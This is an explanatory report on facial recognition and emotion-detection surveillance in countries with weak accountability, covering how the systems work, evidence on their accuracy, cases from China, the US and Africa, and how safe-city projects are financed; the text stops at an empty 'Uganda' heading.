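# Surveillance and emotion-detection AI in countries with weak public accountability

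## What do surveillance and emotion-detection systems do, and who checks them?

Surveillance AI is software that interprets video, sound and personal records so that an organisation can identify people, track them or draw conclusions about them. Its operators, the state bodies and companies that run these systems and act on their output, include police forces, prisons, border agencies, schools and transport companies. A system's surveilled population is everyone it monitors, with or without their knowledge or consent.

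Facial recognition identifies a person by comparing an image of their face with stored images. Emotion detection software, also called emotion recognition, infers feelings or intentions from the face, voice, posture or bodily signals. Much of the equipment is the same across countries, but the rules differ, and so do the chances that someone outside the operator can find out what a system does and stop it.

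### From a face to a police stop

The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) sets out the official terms for live facial recognition in England and Wales, and it is a fair guide to the technique anywhere. A camera covers a "zone of recognition", the part of its view where light and focus are good enough to read a face. Software finds the faces in each frame and computes a biometric template for each one, a set of numbers that describes the face's features. A template works only with the algorithm that produced it, so operators have a reason to keep the original photographs, which they need to recompute every template if they change algorithms.

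Next the software compares the template with those on a watchlist, the set of stored faces that the system searches for, and gives each comparison a similarity score. A score above the threshold the operator has chosen sets off an alert. An officer then looks at the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person.

If the operator lowers the threshold, the system flags more of the people on the watchlist but also more people who merely resemble them. The College of Policing illustrates the two rates with a system that correctly flags nine of every ten watchlisted people who pass and gives one false alert per 1,000 passers-by. Suppose a station has those rates, 50,000 passengers a day and ten watchlisted people among them. The system will produce nine correct alerts and about fifty false ones. Roughly five in six alerts will be for the wrong person, even though both rates seem good,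 so the outcome depends heavily on the officer who compares the pictures.

According to the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*, British police must also tell the public about the camera, which they do with signs, and the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone not on the watchlist. An operator elsewhere could leave out the signs, the deletion and the officer's second look, and the software would still match faces.

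### From a signal to an emotion label

Emotion detection grew out of affective computing, a field that the computer scientist Rosalind Picard introduced in the 1990s. According to *To Regulate or to Be Regulated?* (Uğuz, 2025), the software uses facial expressions, voice, gestures, words and bodily measurements, with or without the person's awareness.

An emotion-detection system that Baltrušaitis, McDuff and colleagues built in 2011 is old, but its stages are easy to see. The software tracked 22 points on the face in ordinary video and used them to work out the direction of the head and a set of "action units", small movements such as the raising of an eyebrow. A statistical model grouped sequences of these movements into gestures. Another model used the gestures so far to estimate the probability of each of several emotional states, and the system labelled the clip with the most probable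 one.

Newer systems tend to learn their features from large sets of labelled examples, though the order of the stages is much the same. If the software always picks the most probable state, it will report one however low its probability. With six labels, it can report "angry" at a probability of 0.2, and an operator who sees only the word can't tell how close the other labels were.

Emotion-detection systems label what a person seems to feel, and the operator decides what to do with the label. *INTU-AI* (Garcia, Grilo and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for Portugal's military criminal police that runs separate models on a person's face, voice and words during an interrogation. Its report gives the top emotion for every ten seconds, and the investigator looks for mismatches that might mean the person is hiding something. The developers tested the tool by asking inspectors how usable and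 useful they found it, which doesn't measure whether the labels were right. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that a roll-call system at Panyu Prison in Guangzhou flagged prisoners who supposedly showed anger, and that a prison psychologist then stepped in. Scientists dispute whether anyone can read feelings reliably from a face, so a flag could lead to intervention even when the prisoner isn't angry.

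Transport for London also tried emotion detection on travellers at some Underground stations, with the stated aims of preventing crime, measuring satisfaction and attracting advertisers, according to *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* (Uguz, 2025).

### The control centre

A match or a label is more useful to an operator who can connect it to other records. Control centres, which American police call real-time crime centres, make these connections. According to Stanford Law School's *Axon Fusus & Lightpost* (2026), the record of a vendor's talk, the New York City Police Department set up the first one in 2005. A centre can now be a room full of screens or a single laptop, if it merges the feeds into one picture. Officers or civilian analysts still do most of the work in American centres, though the Police Executive Research Forum (2026) notes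 that some agencies have begun to automate parts of it.

Many governments buy street cameras, recognition software and a police control centre together as a safe city system. *Safety and regulating risks* (Roberts, 2023) describes Ghana's contracts, which cover 800 cameras in a first phase and 8,400 in a second. They also include 50 number-plate readers at checkpoints, a backup data centre and video analysis software.

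A camera alone records a face, a place and a time. A search of an identity database can put a name to the face, and a vehicle register can do the same for a number plate. *Digital Surveillance in Africa* (Roberts and Mare, 2025) singles out biometric identity systems because they could tie every other kind of surveillance data to one verified person. That would include phone data, since the governments studied were making phone companies collect identity details from everyone who uses a SIM card. However, a government that owns all these databases has not necessarily linked them.

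Ryan and colleagues pieced together an account of the "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district from procurement documents and press reports. Neighbourhood platforms send data to township platforms, which pass it to the district centre. By 2021 the system had at least 290,000 cameras. It tracks waste disposal, park visitors and emergency calls, and in 2019 a Shanghai news outlet reported that it shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police. One township sought bids for software that would detect illegally parked vehicles and raise an alarm when crowds gathered, but did not specify which gatherings should trigger the alarm.

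Such an alarm could prevent a crush or help break up a demonstration, and the operator could switch from one use to the other without buying anything new. Once a control centre exists, it is therefore easy to use the system for purposes other than the one that justified it, which is known as function creep. Ugandan authorities used Huawei's facial recognition to target hundreds of supporters of the opposition politician Bobi Wine for arrest, although Huawei maintains that its system is for public safety. Researchers who surveyed 11 African countries told the South China Morning Post in 2026 that such repurposing was frequent.

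Local police departments in the United States use number-plate cameras from Flock Safety, which has sold nearly 80,000 cameras to police, shops, schools and churches. According to *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026), from the University of Michigan's STPP, local officers searched Flock's database for "illegal immigration" before the federal immigration agency had any official contract with the company, some of them in states that forbid local police to enforce immigration rules.

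Older control-centre tools could search video only for a few dozen preset things, such as a face or a make of car. With language and vision models, an analyst can now type a description, such as two men handing a bag to each other, and retrieve the moment from thousands of hours of footage, as The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026) explains. The software can then assemble months of one person's movements. In China, Ryan and colleagues found that many police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had connected DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to their platforms. One county force in Gansu said its version could analyse suspects' trajectories. Ryan and colleagues judge these uses to be at an early stage and warn that officials and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate. By June 2026, though, Chinese procurement data showed purchases of cameras and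 software that retrieve footage from written prompts. Typed searches are harder to audit than a watchlist because they leave no record unless the operator keeps a log.

### Who can demand an explanation

These systems give operators information about the public, but public accountability depends on information about the operators. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be as formal as a fine or as informal as having to account for oneself in front of television cameras. Public accountability, as used here, also requires the forum to be independent of the operator.

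Bovens distinguishes accountability from merely supplying information by the possibility of consequences, and he treats transparency only as a precondition. A police force that publishes a map of its cameras has been transparent, but it is still not accountable if nobody can make it answer questions about the map.

A surveillance operator may have to answer to several forums. A legislature can question the responsible minister or refuse funding. A data regulator, which supervises how organisations handle personal information, may be able to inspect or suspend a system. Courts can declare a system unlawful and award compensation, but only if someone brings a case. Auditors examine contracts and spending. The press has no formal power, but Bovens counts journalists among the forums because bad publicity can end a career. Companies also answer to customers, who can take their business elsewhere,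 and employees, who can object to a project or leave. Bovens is cautious about groups of clients and citizens, because they often cannot judge or punish anyone.

Even a body determined to hold someone accountable can struggle to identify who is responsible, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. For example, one company supplies the algorithm, a foreign bank lends the money, a ministry compiles the watchlist, and a police officer stops the person flagged.

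Accountability is weak when the duty to explain is missing, unenforced or owed only to bodies that the operator controls. This weakness is a matter of degree. Morocco's data regulator acted as a check when it announced a moratorium on facial recognition over privacy and human rights concerns and called for longer consultations. The moratorium then lapsed, and in August 2022 Morocco began inviting bids for a facial recognition system at Rabat-Salé airport.

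### A commuter at the station

Operators and the people they watch are unequal in four ways: who knows what the system does, who decides on it, who can avoid it, and who can obtain a remedy. In a hypothetical case, a hospital cleaner passes through a central station at six every morning. One day the system matches her face to someone on the watchlist and labels her "agitated". Two officers take her aside for an hour, so she misses the start of her shift and loses part of her pay.

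She does not know that there was a score or how close it came to the threshold. The officers may not know either, if their screen showed only an alert. Real defendants in Shanghai have been in a similar position. Prosecutors there use software that assesses how dangerous a suspect is. Ryan and colleagues report that two academics with inside access to the software found that prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation but withheld the data, the algorithm and the accuracy figures behind it.

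The stop resulted from earlier decisions about where to set the threshold, whose names to put on the watchlist, and whether to show officers an emotion label. If the police made all these decisions with the vendor, neither the cleaner nor anyone she voted for had a say.

The cleaner could not easily have avoided the camera, because she has only one train she can take. A commuter with a car might skip the station, at least until number-plate readers are installed on the ring road. Covering her face might not help much either. After the 2022 protests in China against Covid lockdowns, police traced and visited people who had covered their faces.

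To get a remedy, she would need a body that can hear her complaint, but Roberts found no legal mechanism for appeal in the African countries he and his colleagues studied. She would also need the score as evidence, and she never saw it. The lack of an appeal process also hurts the operator, because if nobody can complain about false alerts, staff at headquarters have little reason to notice that the threshold is too low.

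### Democracies without rules, autocracies with many

A country can hold free elections and still have few laws on how its police may use cameras. Kiowa County Press' *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* describes the United States this way, and even where a law existed, it did not stop the immigration searches in Flock's database. American forums can act when they choose to. In 2019, San Francisco became the first city in the country to ban facial recognition surveillance in public spaces, but the ban protects people only within the city.

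China has the reverse arrangement, with detailed rules for companies. A 2025 national standard requires generative AI providers to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable". They must also check at least 4,000 items from each collection by hand and test the model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. In Bovens's terms, these companies are actors answerable to a forum that can punish them, but the forum's concerns are political content and the stability of the state.

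The Chinese police who run the cameras face no comparable check from outside the Communist Party, which controls the police, prosecutors and courts. Chinese courts acquitted 418 people in 2024, and the conviction rate was 99.7%. If the cleaner lived in Shanghai, strict rules would govern what a chatbot could tell her about politics, and she would be very unlikely to get an independent hearing about the camera.

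## How does emotion detection give power even when it is wrong?

Software that labels the hospital cleaner "agitated" probably relies on basic-emotion theory. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued from the 1960s that people everywhere show a few emotions, usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, through the same facial movements. He and Wallace Friesen added that very brief movements, called micro-expressions, reveal feelings a person is trying to hide. Psychologists have disputed both claims for decades, as ARTICLE 19's *Emotional Entanglement* (2021) recounts.

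The theory suits software because it links a feeling to a facial pattern that a program can look for. In the products that researchers use most, a raised inner brow, a lowered brow and drooping corners of the mouth typically count as sadness, according to *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships*. If the theory is wrong, a system can measure the face correctly and still misjudge what the person feels.

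### What a face gives away

In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a review of about 1,000 papers on faces and feelings. They accepted that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict. But according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, they wrote that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said that angry people scowl about 25% of the time. Pocket's essay *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives about 35%, which covers urban cultures and includes partial scowls. At either rate, a system that looks for scowls would miss most anger. It would also flag people who are concentrating or confused, since they scowl too.

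Vendors report much better results. The makers of FaceReader 10, a commercial product, claim 98.7% and 97.2% accuracy on two sets of posed photographs, and *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) corroborated the claim. But when the researchers ran the software on 7,442 clips of actors speaking set sentences at different emotional intensities, it did worse than random guessing. Even these clips were easier than footage from a station, because they were recorded in a controlled setting.

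Spontaneous expressions are even harder to classify. *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (2026), from University College London, tested the commercial system AFFDEX on 250 clips, mostly of people watching emotional films. It chose the right emotion 34.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It got 94% of the happy clips right, but only 16% of the fearful ones and 14% of the sad ones, and it labelled 85 of the 200 clips of other emotions "happy". It was also more accurate on men's faces (40%) than on women's (28.8%). Some of the errors may come from viewers who did not feel what the film was meant to provoke, but that could hardly explain so wide a gap between happiness and fear.

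A security agency would most want to detect fear. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) put 32 people in a driving simulator and had them turn a knob to show how comfortable they felt. The ratings fell sharply when the car cornered and braked hard. The software could analyse 24 of the faces, and 15 of those showed no detectable reaction to the critical event. It labelled eight of the other nine "happy", and fear was never the dominant label.

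Emotion detection also often misreads calm people. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), a module that reads emotion from faces matched what users said they felt in 23.8% of cases, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. It labelled users as disgusted in five of the eight cases where they said they were paying attention. The study is small, but a bias towards negative labels matters a good deal if a guard is reading them.

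It is still unclear whether general-purpose AI models can detect emotions reliably. GPT-4o correctly identified 86% of a standard set of expression photographs, according to EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, but it scored below 25% in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), mainly because many of the faces were blurry. Newer models will probably handle blur better, but a higher score would not necessarily mean that they can identify what people feel. Latif, Ali and colleagues point out in *AI-Based Emotion Recognition* (2022) that most datasets are labelled by annotators looking at the pictures, not by the people in them, so a model that agreed with every annotator would reproduce their guesses.

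### Faces the software has seen less often

Annotators' guesses also depend on whose faces they know. In a study that ARTICLE 19 describes, Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems. Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, rated Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's system rated them three times as angry. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* reports that people in East Asia often recognise the standard Western faces for fear, anger, surprise and disgust less well than people in Western countries do. If the supposedly universal faces are partly Western conventions, a system trained on them will apply those conventions wherever a government installs it.

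Developers are trying to correct this. In *Beyond Universality*, Singh, Dandapat and colleagues (2026) assembled 23,934 video clips of African, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian people, because the usual datasets contain mostly Western and East Asian faces. They measured how strongly each group moved each part of the face on average, and adjusting a recognition model with these profiles improved its results. But to build the profiles, they had to sort everyone into the four ethnic groups, partly with software that estimates ethnicity from the face. They also derived a global profile for practical use, but a police force that preferred the group profiles would have a reason to classify people by ethnicity before judging their mood.

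### The reply from the vendors

Companies that sell these systems often accept that a face alone is not enough, so they add voice, posture, heart rate, words and context. For example, the Chinese company Xinktech's interrogation system combines facial expression, posture, physiological data and the meaning of what a suspect says.

The driving study partly supports this reply. When van Elburg and colleagues gave a model the motion of the car and the sweat response of the passenger's skin, its output correlated well with the discomfort people reported. The car's motion is the kind of context the vendors mean. However, skin responds in a similar way to fear, motion sickness and mental effort, so the signal can show that a person is reacting but not why. The researchers could make up for that in the simulator because they had designed the one event that mattered, but police at a station don't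 know why a passenger is sweating.

Extra signals, such as gestures, can also help AI recognize emotions other than the ones the authorities are looking for. In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, the best of three AI models correctly identified 85% of positive gestures, compared with 76% for human observers, but only 59% of negative gestures, compared with 77% for humans. The company Hume AI describes a larger study in which participants rated their own feelings in 34 categories while cameras recorded their faces. Studies on this scale find that faces carry information about the feelings people report. But Hume AI's participants were told to react expressively, whereas a frightened suspect may be suppressing their expressions.

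The vendors are probably right that a system that uses several signals can answer a narrow question in a setting its designers control. None of these tests took place in a police station, prison or border post, and none tried to detect an intention to do harm.

### Fifty thousand false alerts

Suppose, generously, that such a system existed and screened 1,000,000 travellers, 10 of whom intended harm. Suppose it caught 90% of those 10 and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else.

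| | Intend harm | Do not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 9 | about 50,000 | about 50,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 949,990 | about 949,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9 of about 50,009 alerts are right, or about 0.02%. This is far worse than the face-matching system at the station, where one alert in six was right, because people who intend harm are much rarer than people on a watchlist. Cutting the false-alert rate fiftyfold, to 0.1%, would still leave about 1,000 false alerts, and more than 99% of alerts would be wrong. For half the alerts to be right, the system could wrongly flag only nine people in a million.

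An operator may never notice that its emotion detector is wrong, because its officers still catch people. If one traveller in 200 carries drugs, false papers or something else illegal, officers who stopped 50,000 people at random would catch about 250 of them, and so would officers who followed a useless emotion detector. Each find makes a good story. Global Times' *China leads in emotion recognition tech, reinforces privacy rules to tackle abuse* (2021) opens with officers at a highway checkpoint who stop a car because the passengers look strangely nervous, and find drugs. A local news story credited a system from the company Alpha Hawkeye with the capture of 153 "criminals" at Yiwu railway station in a year. Its headline was about people who held two state identity cards, which has little to do with emotion.

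To find out whether the software adds anything, the operator would have to stop some travellers at random and compare the results, or count the stops that turned up nothing. Nobody inside has much reason to do either. The thousands of travellers whom officers stopped for no good reason have the missing evidence, but without appeals, the operator hears about the nine and the 250 and almost nothing about the rest.

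Even when an error comes to light, the operator can blame the person being monitored. ARTICLE 19 found that Chinese security research often attributes false positives to people deliberately feigning emotions. By contrast, when the United States began training airport officers in 2007 to pick out suspicious passengers by their behaviour and expressions, government auditors, the Department of Homeland Security and the American Civil Liberties Union exposed the programme's weak scientific basis and racial profiling. An article promoting Alpha Hawkeye later glossed over these findings, citing the programme as a precedent and comparing its supposed cost of $20 per screening with the company's own $0.80.

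### What ARTICLE 19 found in China

A January 2021 study by ARTICLE 19, a London organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression, remains a basic source on the Chinese emotion-detection market. Its researchers, Vidushi Marda and Shazeda Ahmed, began with two Chinese academic databases and a company directory, Tianyancha, which listed 19 firms under emotion recognition. They kept the eight that worked in policing, driving or education. Articles about those eight led them to 19 more, for a total of 27. They then searched Chinese-language news for what each firm sold and to whom. The study concentrated on places that people can seldom avoid, although employers and shops also buy emotion detection.

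Ten of the firms supplied the police with products for early warning in crowds, closer monitoring of people already under suspicion, and interrogation. CM Cross's interrogation platform displays a "tension index" with outcomes such as "normal" and "additional inspection suggested". Police forces helped to build some of these systems. Officers worked with Xinktech to label more than 2,000 hours of video, and the police in Liupanshui gave archived interrogations to a start-up called Miaodong, which then said its accuracy had risen from 50% to 80%. That figure means little unless we know what counted as a correct answer. If interrogators supplied the labels, the software may only have learned to reproduce their judgments.

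Eleven firms sold emotion-detection systems to schools. At Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, a system from the camera maker Hikvision graded pupils A, B or C on their expressions and behaviour and flagged inattentive pupils to teachers. A display from Taigusys Computing, which also supplies prisons, sorts pupils into types, including the "falsely earnest type", who listens attentively but gets bad marks.

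In transport, most products monitored drivers. When a Great Wall Motors car classified a reporter as angry, it played livelier music. The insurer Ping An demonstrated a system that predicts driving risk from facial expressions. Researchers in Xi'an proposed using cameras at toll booths to spot drivers about to avoid paying, though ARTICLE 19 found no sign of a trial.

Marda and Ahmed had much better evidence of what companies were offering than of what police and schools were using. They chose the 27 companies partly because credible sources named a customer or a pilot, so the companies are not a random sample of the industry. Alpha Hawkeye had run pilots in stations and airports in several cities, but did not make clear whether these used emotion detection or only facial recognition. Lenovo had sold education technology to more than a dozen provinces, but the researchers could not tell how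 many had deployed the emotion features, as the Taipei Times (2021) also reported. It was also unclear whether Miaodong still existed. In 2019, a Chinese industry figure said that only a few schools and police bureaus had such products, according to Axios' *China touts dubious emotion recognition tech*.

### Inside prisons and police stations

Chen Wei, the founder of Taigusys, told the Guardian in a 2021 interview carried by the Taipei Times that the company's systems connected 60,000 cameras in about 300 prisons, detention centres and remand facilities. He said the systems could predict dangerous behaviour among prisoners and detect potential criminals at police checkpoints. The police used one system that also tagged Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from the Xinjiang region, but not Han Chinese. Chen said security services in Thailand and some African countries used it too.

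All of this comes from a salesman, who had reasons to exaggerate the company's size and how well its products work. But he also made an unflattering remark about his customers, saying that police often try to wear prisoners down by keeping them awake. He offered the software as a way to prevent the suicides that can follow.

The evidence from Xinjiang is more disturbing but less well supported. In May 2021 the BBC reported that an unnamed software engineer said he had installed emotion-detection cameras in police stations there. *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs* (2021), RNZ's copy of the report, says he showed the BBC five photographs of Uyghur detainees and claimed the police had tested the system on them. The camera stood three metres from a person whom officers had locked into a restraint chair by the wrists and ankles. The software drew a pie chart with a red segment for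 a negative or anxious state of mind. The engineer said the system's purpose was "pre-judgement without any credible evidence".

The engineer feared for his safety, so the BBC withheld his name and his employer's. As a result, outsiders cannot check how many stations had the cameras, how long the tests lasted, or whether a red segment changed what happened to anyone. The Chinese embassy in London did not answer questions about the software and said that the rights of all ethnic groups in Xinjiang were fully guaranteed. Chinese industry exhibitors had already said in 2019 that the technology was going into Xinjiang, which makes a test plausible but does not confirm the details of the engineer's account.

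More recent evidence makes Chen's account of prisons easier to believe. The roll-call system at Panyu Prison, which Ryan and colleagues described in 2025, is the kind of product he was selling, and its flags reportedly led to interventions. Portugal's interrogation tool, from the same year, suggests that police outside China also want emotion labels. The most important missing evidence is how often the labels were right, and neither case provides it.

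### How a wrong score works on people

A wrong score can still give an officer a reason to act. An officer who wants to question a traveller can point to the software's message, "additional inspection suggested", instead of having to say what looked suspicious. Ignoring the message is also risky, because if the traveller later hurts someone, there will be a record that the officer let a flagged person go. The officer faces no consequences for stopping an innocent person who can't complain. So an officer who doubts the software may still follow its suggestion.

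A person stopped because of an emotion reading has to disprove a claim about their own mind. A ticket or a witness can show that someone was elsewhere, but no similar evidence can show that they were not tense. A denial may not help, because basic-emotion theory treats facial expressions as more reliable than words, and a calm manner can count as an attempt to hide something. Sophie Richardson of Human Rights Watch, who saw the BBC's material, objected that people under enormous pressure were "understandably nervous" and that the system treated this as a sign of guilt.

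Staying silent may not protect a suspect either. In its pitch to law enforcement, the Chinese company EmoKit said that changes to criminal law had raised the standards for evidence and that police urgently needed new technology to break cases in time. ARTICLE 19 takes this to mean that the software could get round suspects' new protections. A 2014 paper from the People's Public Security University of China proposed a way to question suspects after the law stopped letting police force them to prove their own guilt. Investigators would mention names and objects connected with the crime and watch for micro-expressions, treating any word that produced one as a "clue". Even if the clues were random, the investigator could use them to decide where to press, and a suspect who believed in the machine might think it pointless to stay silent.

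Emotion detection also changes how people behave, even when it is inaccurate, as long as they believe that someone will act on its output. After the cameras arrived at the Hangzhou school, one pupil said, "I haven't dared to be absent-minded in class." Others found that the system classed them as concentrating if they stared straight ahead. Chinese academics worried that pupils would develop "performative personalities". Chen presented the same effect as a selling point, saying that prisoners become more docile because they know the system is monitoring them. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or action because they may be watched, and here it extends to facial expressions.

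Events at the same school suggest that the belief can fade. Pupils noticed that attentive classmates were getting a C and began to discount the system. "We don't look at this thing too often," one said. A teacher admitted glancing at the screen in class but had never criticised a pupil for appearing on it. In spring 2019 the school announced that it had stopped assessing facial expressions, though it kept the behaviour scores. At another school, in Chifeng, pupils unplugged the cameras the day before their final exams. A prisoner who did the same would presumably risk harsher punishment than a pupil. Wrong scores have the most power where the operator can punish people and those people cannot safely test whether it will.

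### Would accuracy remove the harm?

More accurate software would help some people. It would wrongly label Black travellers as angry less often. If Chen is right about suicides in detention, a system that could actually detect despair might save lives, provided the staff responded with care.

Even accurate emotion detection does not reveal what a person intends. People at an airport fear flying, missing a connection or being turned back at the border, and ARTICLE 19 notes that some find security and immigration lines more stressful than others do. If 5% of the million travellers in the earlier example were afraid, software that detected fear perfectly would correctly flag 50,000 people, almost none of whom would intend any harm. Similarly, a red segment for anxiety would very likely have been accurate for the detainee in the restraint chair, but it would not have revealed the detainee's intentions.

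Some people would be worse off if emotion detection were accurate, because its errors give them some protection. Two researchers at Sichuan Police College proposed a border inspection system for Tibet that would use micro-expressions to find "Tibetan independence elements". Such a system would pick out travellers more or less arbitrarily if it didn't work, but if it were accurate, the police could find people by opinions they had never voiced.

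ARTICLE 19 calls for a complete ban, which would go further than the European Union's partial one. It argues that the science is unsound and that the practice violates rights to privacy, free expression and silence whether or not the science is sound. Campaigners often lead with the first argument because it is easier to demonstrate, but a better product could defeat it and would make the argument from rights more urgent. The cleaner stopped at the station may well have been agitated, since she had a shift to get to, but she lost an hour's work even if the label was correct.

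## How do governments install city surveillance without public consent?

Many African governments have installed city surveillance with almost no public debate. Installing it requires a government to choose a vendor, find the money, sign a contract, put up the cameras and give officers access to them. An outside body could ask questions at each of these steps.

The broadest account of how governments installed city surveillance without public consent is *Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, which the Institute of Development Studies in Brighton, England, published in March 2026. Members of the African Digital Rights Network, a group of 50 activists, analysts and academics, wrote it, and Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi edited it.

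### What eleven governments bought

The researchers studied systems that monitor public spaces by recognising faces or number plates. They gathered what they could about each country's spending, suppliers and laws, and searched court records for cases that relied on the footage. All 11 countries already had such systems, so the study can show how governments acquire them but not how often governments reject them. The researchers also campaign for tighter rules, and the Open Society Foundation paid for the work, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*.

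They put the total cost at at least $2 billion. *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026) lists the figures by country. The last column below shows each country's cost divided by its number of cameras.

| Country | Cost ($ million) | Smart cameras | Cost per camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria | 470 | 10,000 | $47,000 |
| Mauritius | 456 | 4,143 | $110,000 |
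| Kenya | 219 | 2,000 | $110,000 |
| Zambia | 210 | 1,600 | $131,000 |
| Uganda | 189 | 5,000 | $38,000 |
| Senegal | 167 | 500 | $334,000 |
| Mozambique | 147 | 450 | $327,000 |
| Egypt | 58 | 6,000 | $10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 10 | unknown | unknown |
| Algeria | unknown | 5,000 | unknown |
| Rwanda | unknown | 849 | unknown |

The reported average of $240 million per country does not match the listed costs, which total $1.926 billion. That is $175 million each across 11 countries, or $214 million across the nine with known costs. The average is about $240 million only if Zimbabwe is also excluded and the remaining total is divided by eight. The median of the nine, $189 million, better reflects what a typical government spent, because Nigeria and Mauritius account for almost half the total.

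Actual spending is probably higher than these totals. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) notes that governments often keep their spending secret and that public accounts were incomplete even in the nine countries with figures. These missing figures may help explain why Senegal seems to have paid more than 30 times as much per camera as Egypt. The prices also cover different amounts of software, cabling and control-room equipment, so the totals don't show whether a government overpaid.

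### A loan that comes with its supplier

A safe city system usually begins with a vendor's offer of a complete package. In CIVICUS's *African Governments Are Using “smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026), Wakabi says Chinese companies typically supply the cameras, software, data analysis, training and technical support together. Huawei sells the same kind of package to cities in China, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Having one company deliver a working system helps a ministry that has few engineers of its own.

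African governments also have their own reasons to buy. *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (DFRLab, 2023) lists availability, affordable finance, gaps in infrastructure and local security threats as the main ones. *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* (Jili, 2026) argues that most governments want to use technology from several countries without siding with China or the United States. A city council or parliament could ask at this point whether the city needs the system or whether the money would do more good elsewhere, but only if it knows about the offer. Wakabi says that parliaments rarely have information about how these systems work or who can see the data.

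Governments often fund city surveillance with a soft loan from a Chinese state bank, which has easier terms than a commercial loan. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which China's Export-Import Bank might lend $250 million on condition that the government buys cameras from Hikvision and a control centre from Huawei or ZTE. Shinn's *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa* (2026) reports that a loan from the same bank will pay for surveillance systems at 324 sites in eight cities in Guinea.

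Such a loan weakens two ordinary checks, budget scrutiny and competitive bidding. A government that paid for the cameras out of this year's taxes would have to cut other spending or raise more money, and somebody would probably object. A loan moves most of the cost into later years, when other ministers may be in office. It also fixes the supplier before any rival can bid, so even a parliament that has to approve foreign borrowing can only accept or reject the package.

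The bank could do more than parliament, since it can refuse to lend until the borrower passes a privacy law or assesses the risks. However, the condition it is known to set is that the borrower buys Chinese equipment. This is normal for an export bank, and other countries' export lenders also favour their own companies. But it means the only outside body with real leverage over the project wants the sale to go through.

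Governments often keep surveillance contracts secret. For their earlier study of five countries, *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa*, Roberts, Gitahi and colleagues (2023) had to piece together who sold what from export licences, procurement notices, company press releases and news stories. Many contracts were not public, and others omitted the price, according to African Liberty's *African Governments Spend Too Much On Surveillance Tech for the Wrong Reasons*. Without the contract, journalists can't check the price, and auditors may not be able to either if the government classes the deal as a security matter.

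Secrecy matters most before a government signs the deal, because reversing the decision afterwards is expensive. Wakabi warns that governments come to depend on the vendor for maintenance and upgrades. A new parliament that disliked the system would still have to repay the loan and might struggle to find another company to service the equipment.

### Cameras before laws

According to Biometric Update, almost none of the 11 countries has a law specifically about public cameras, facial recognition or AI. CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026) reports that none of them assessed the risks to human rights before installing its system. Several have general data protection laws, and constitutions often protect privacy. But with only a general right to apply, a judge must work out from scratch how long the police may keep facial data or whom they may put on a watchlist. Like the cleaner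 at the station, anyone who sues would also lack the evidence.

Roberts, Wakabi and their co-authors want laws that specify who may collect surveillance data, require a court warrant before they collect it, and set up an oversight body independent of the government, police and judiciary. A warrant works well for tracking a named suspect but less well for a camera that scans everyone who passes, because a judge can't consider thousands of strangers one by one. The judge could instead approve the watchlist, or the place and hours of a search.

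Jili, who teaches at Georgetown University, warns that governments often legitimise surveillance through laws that criminalise ordinary citizens, according to CMS. If an unauthorised march is a crime, for example, a warrant to look for the marchers would be legal. New rules would help most where the courts and the oversight body can say no to the government, but countries with weak accountability lack institutions with that power.

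Linking the cameras to identity records raises similar problems. Nigeria requires people to link their SIM cards to a national identity number, partly to make it harder for criminals to stay anonymous. But the communications minister, Bosun Tijani, says criminals avoid detection by operating outside standard phone networks, and Ozibo reports authorities still have trouble tracing kidnappers' SIM cards. The records therefore cover law-abiding people better than they cover criminals.

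A government's decision to reject a city surveillance package may not last. Malawi was the only one of the five countries in the 2023 study to reject a Chinese safe city system, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023). *Malawi's Telecoms Regulator Proposes AI Surveillance Network for Blantyre* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the country's communications regulator recommended AI cameras across Blantyre after talks with the city assembly. The network is still only a proposal, but if it goes ahead, the regulator will find it harder to criticise a system it recommended.

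### Uganda

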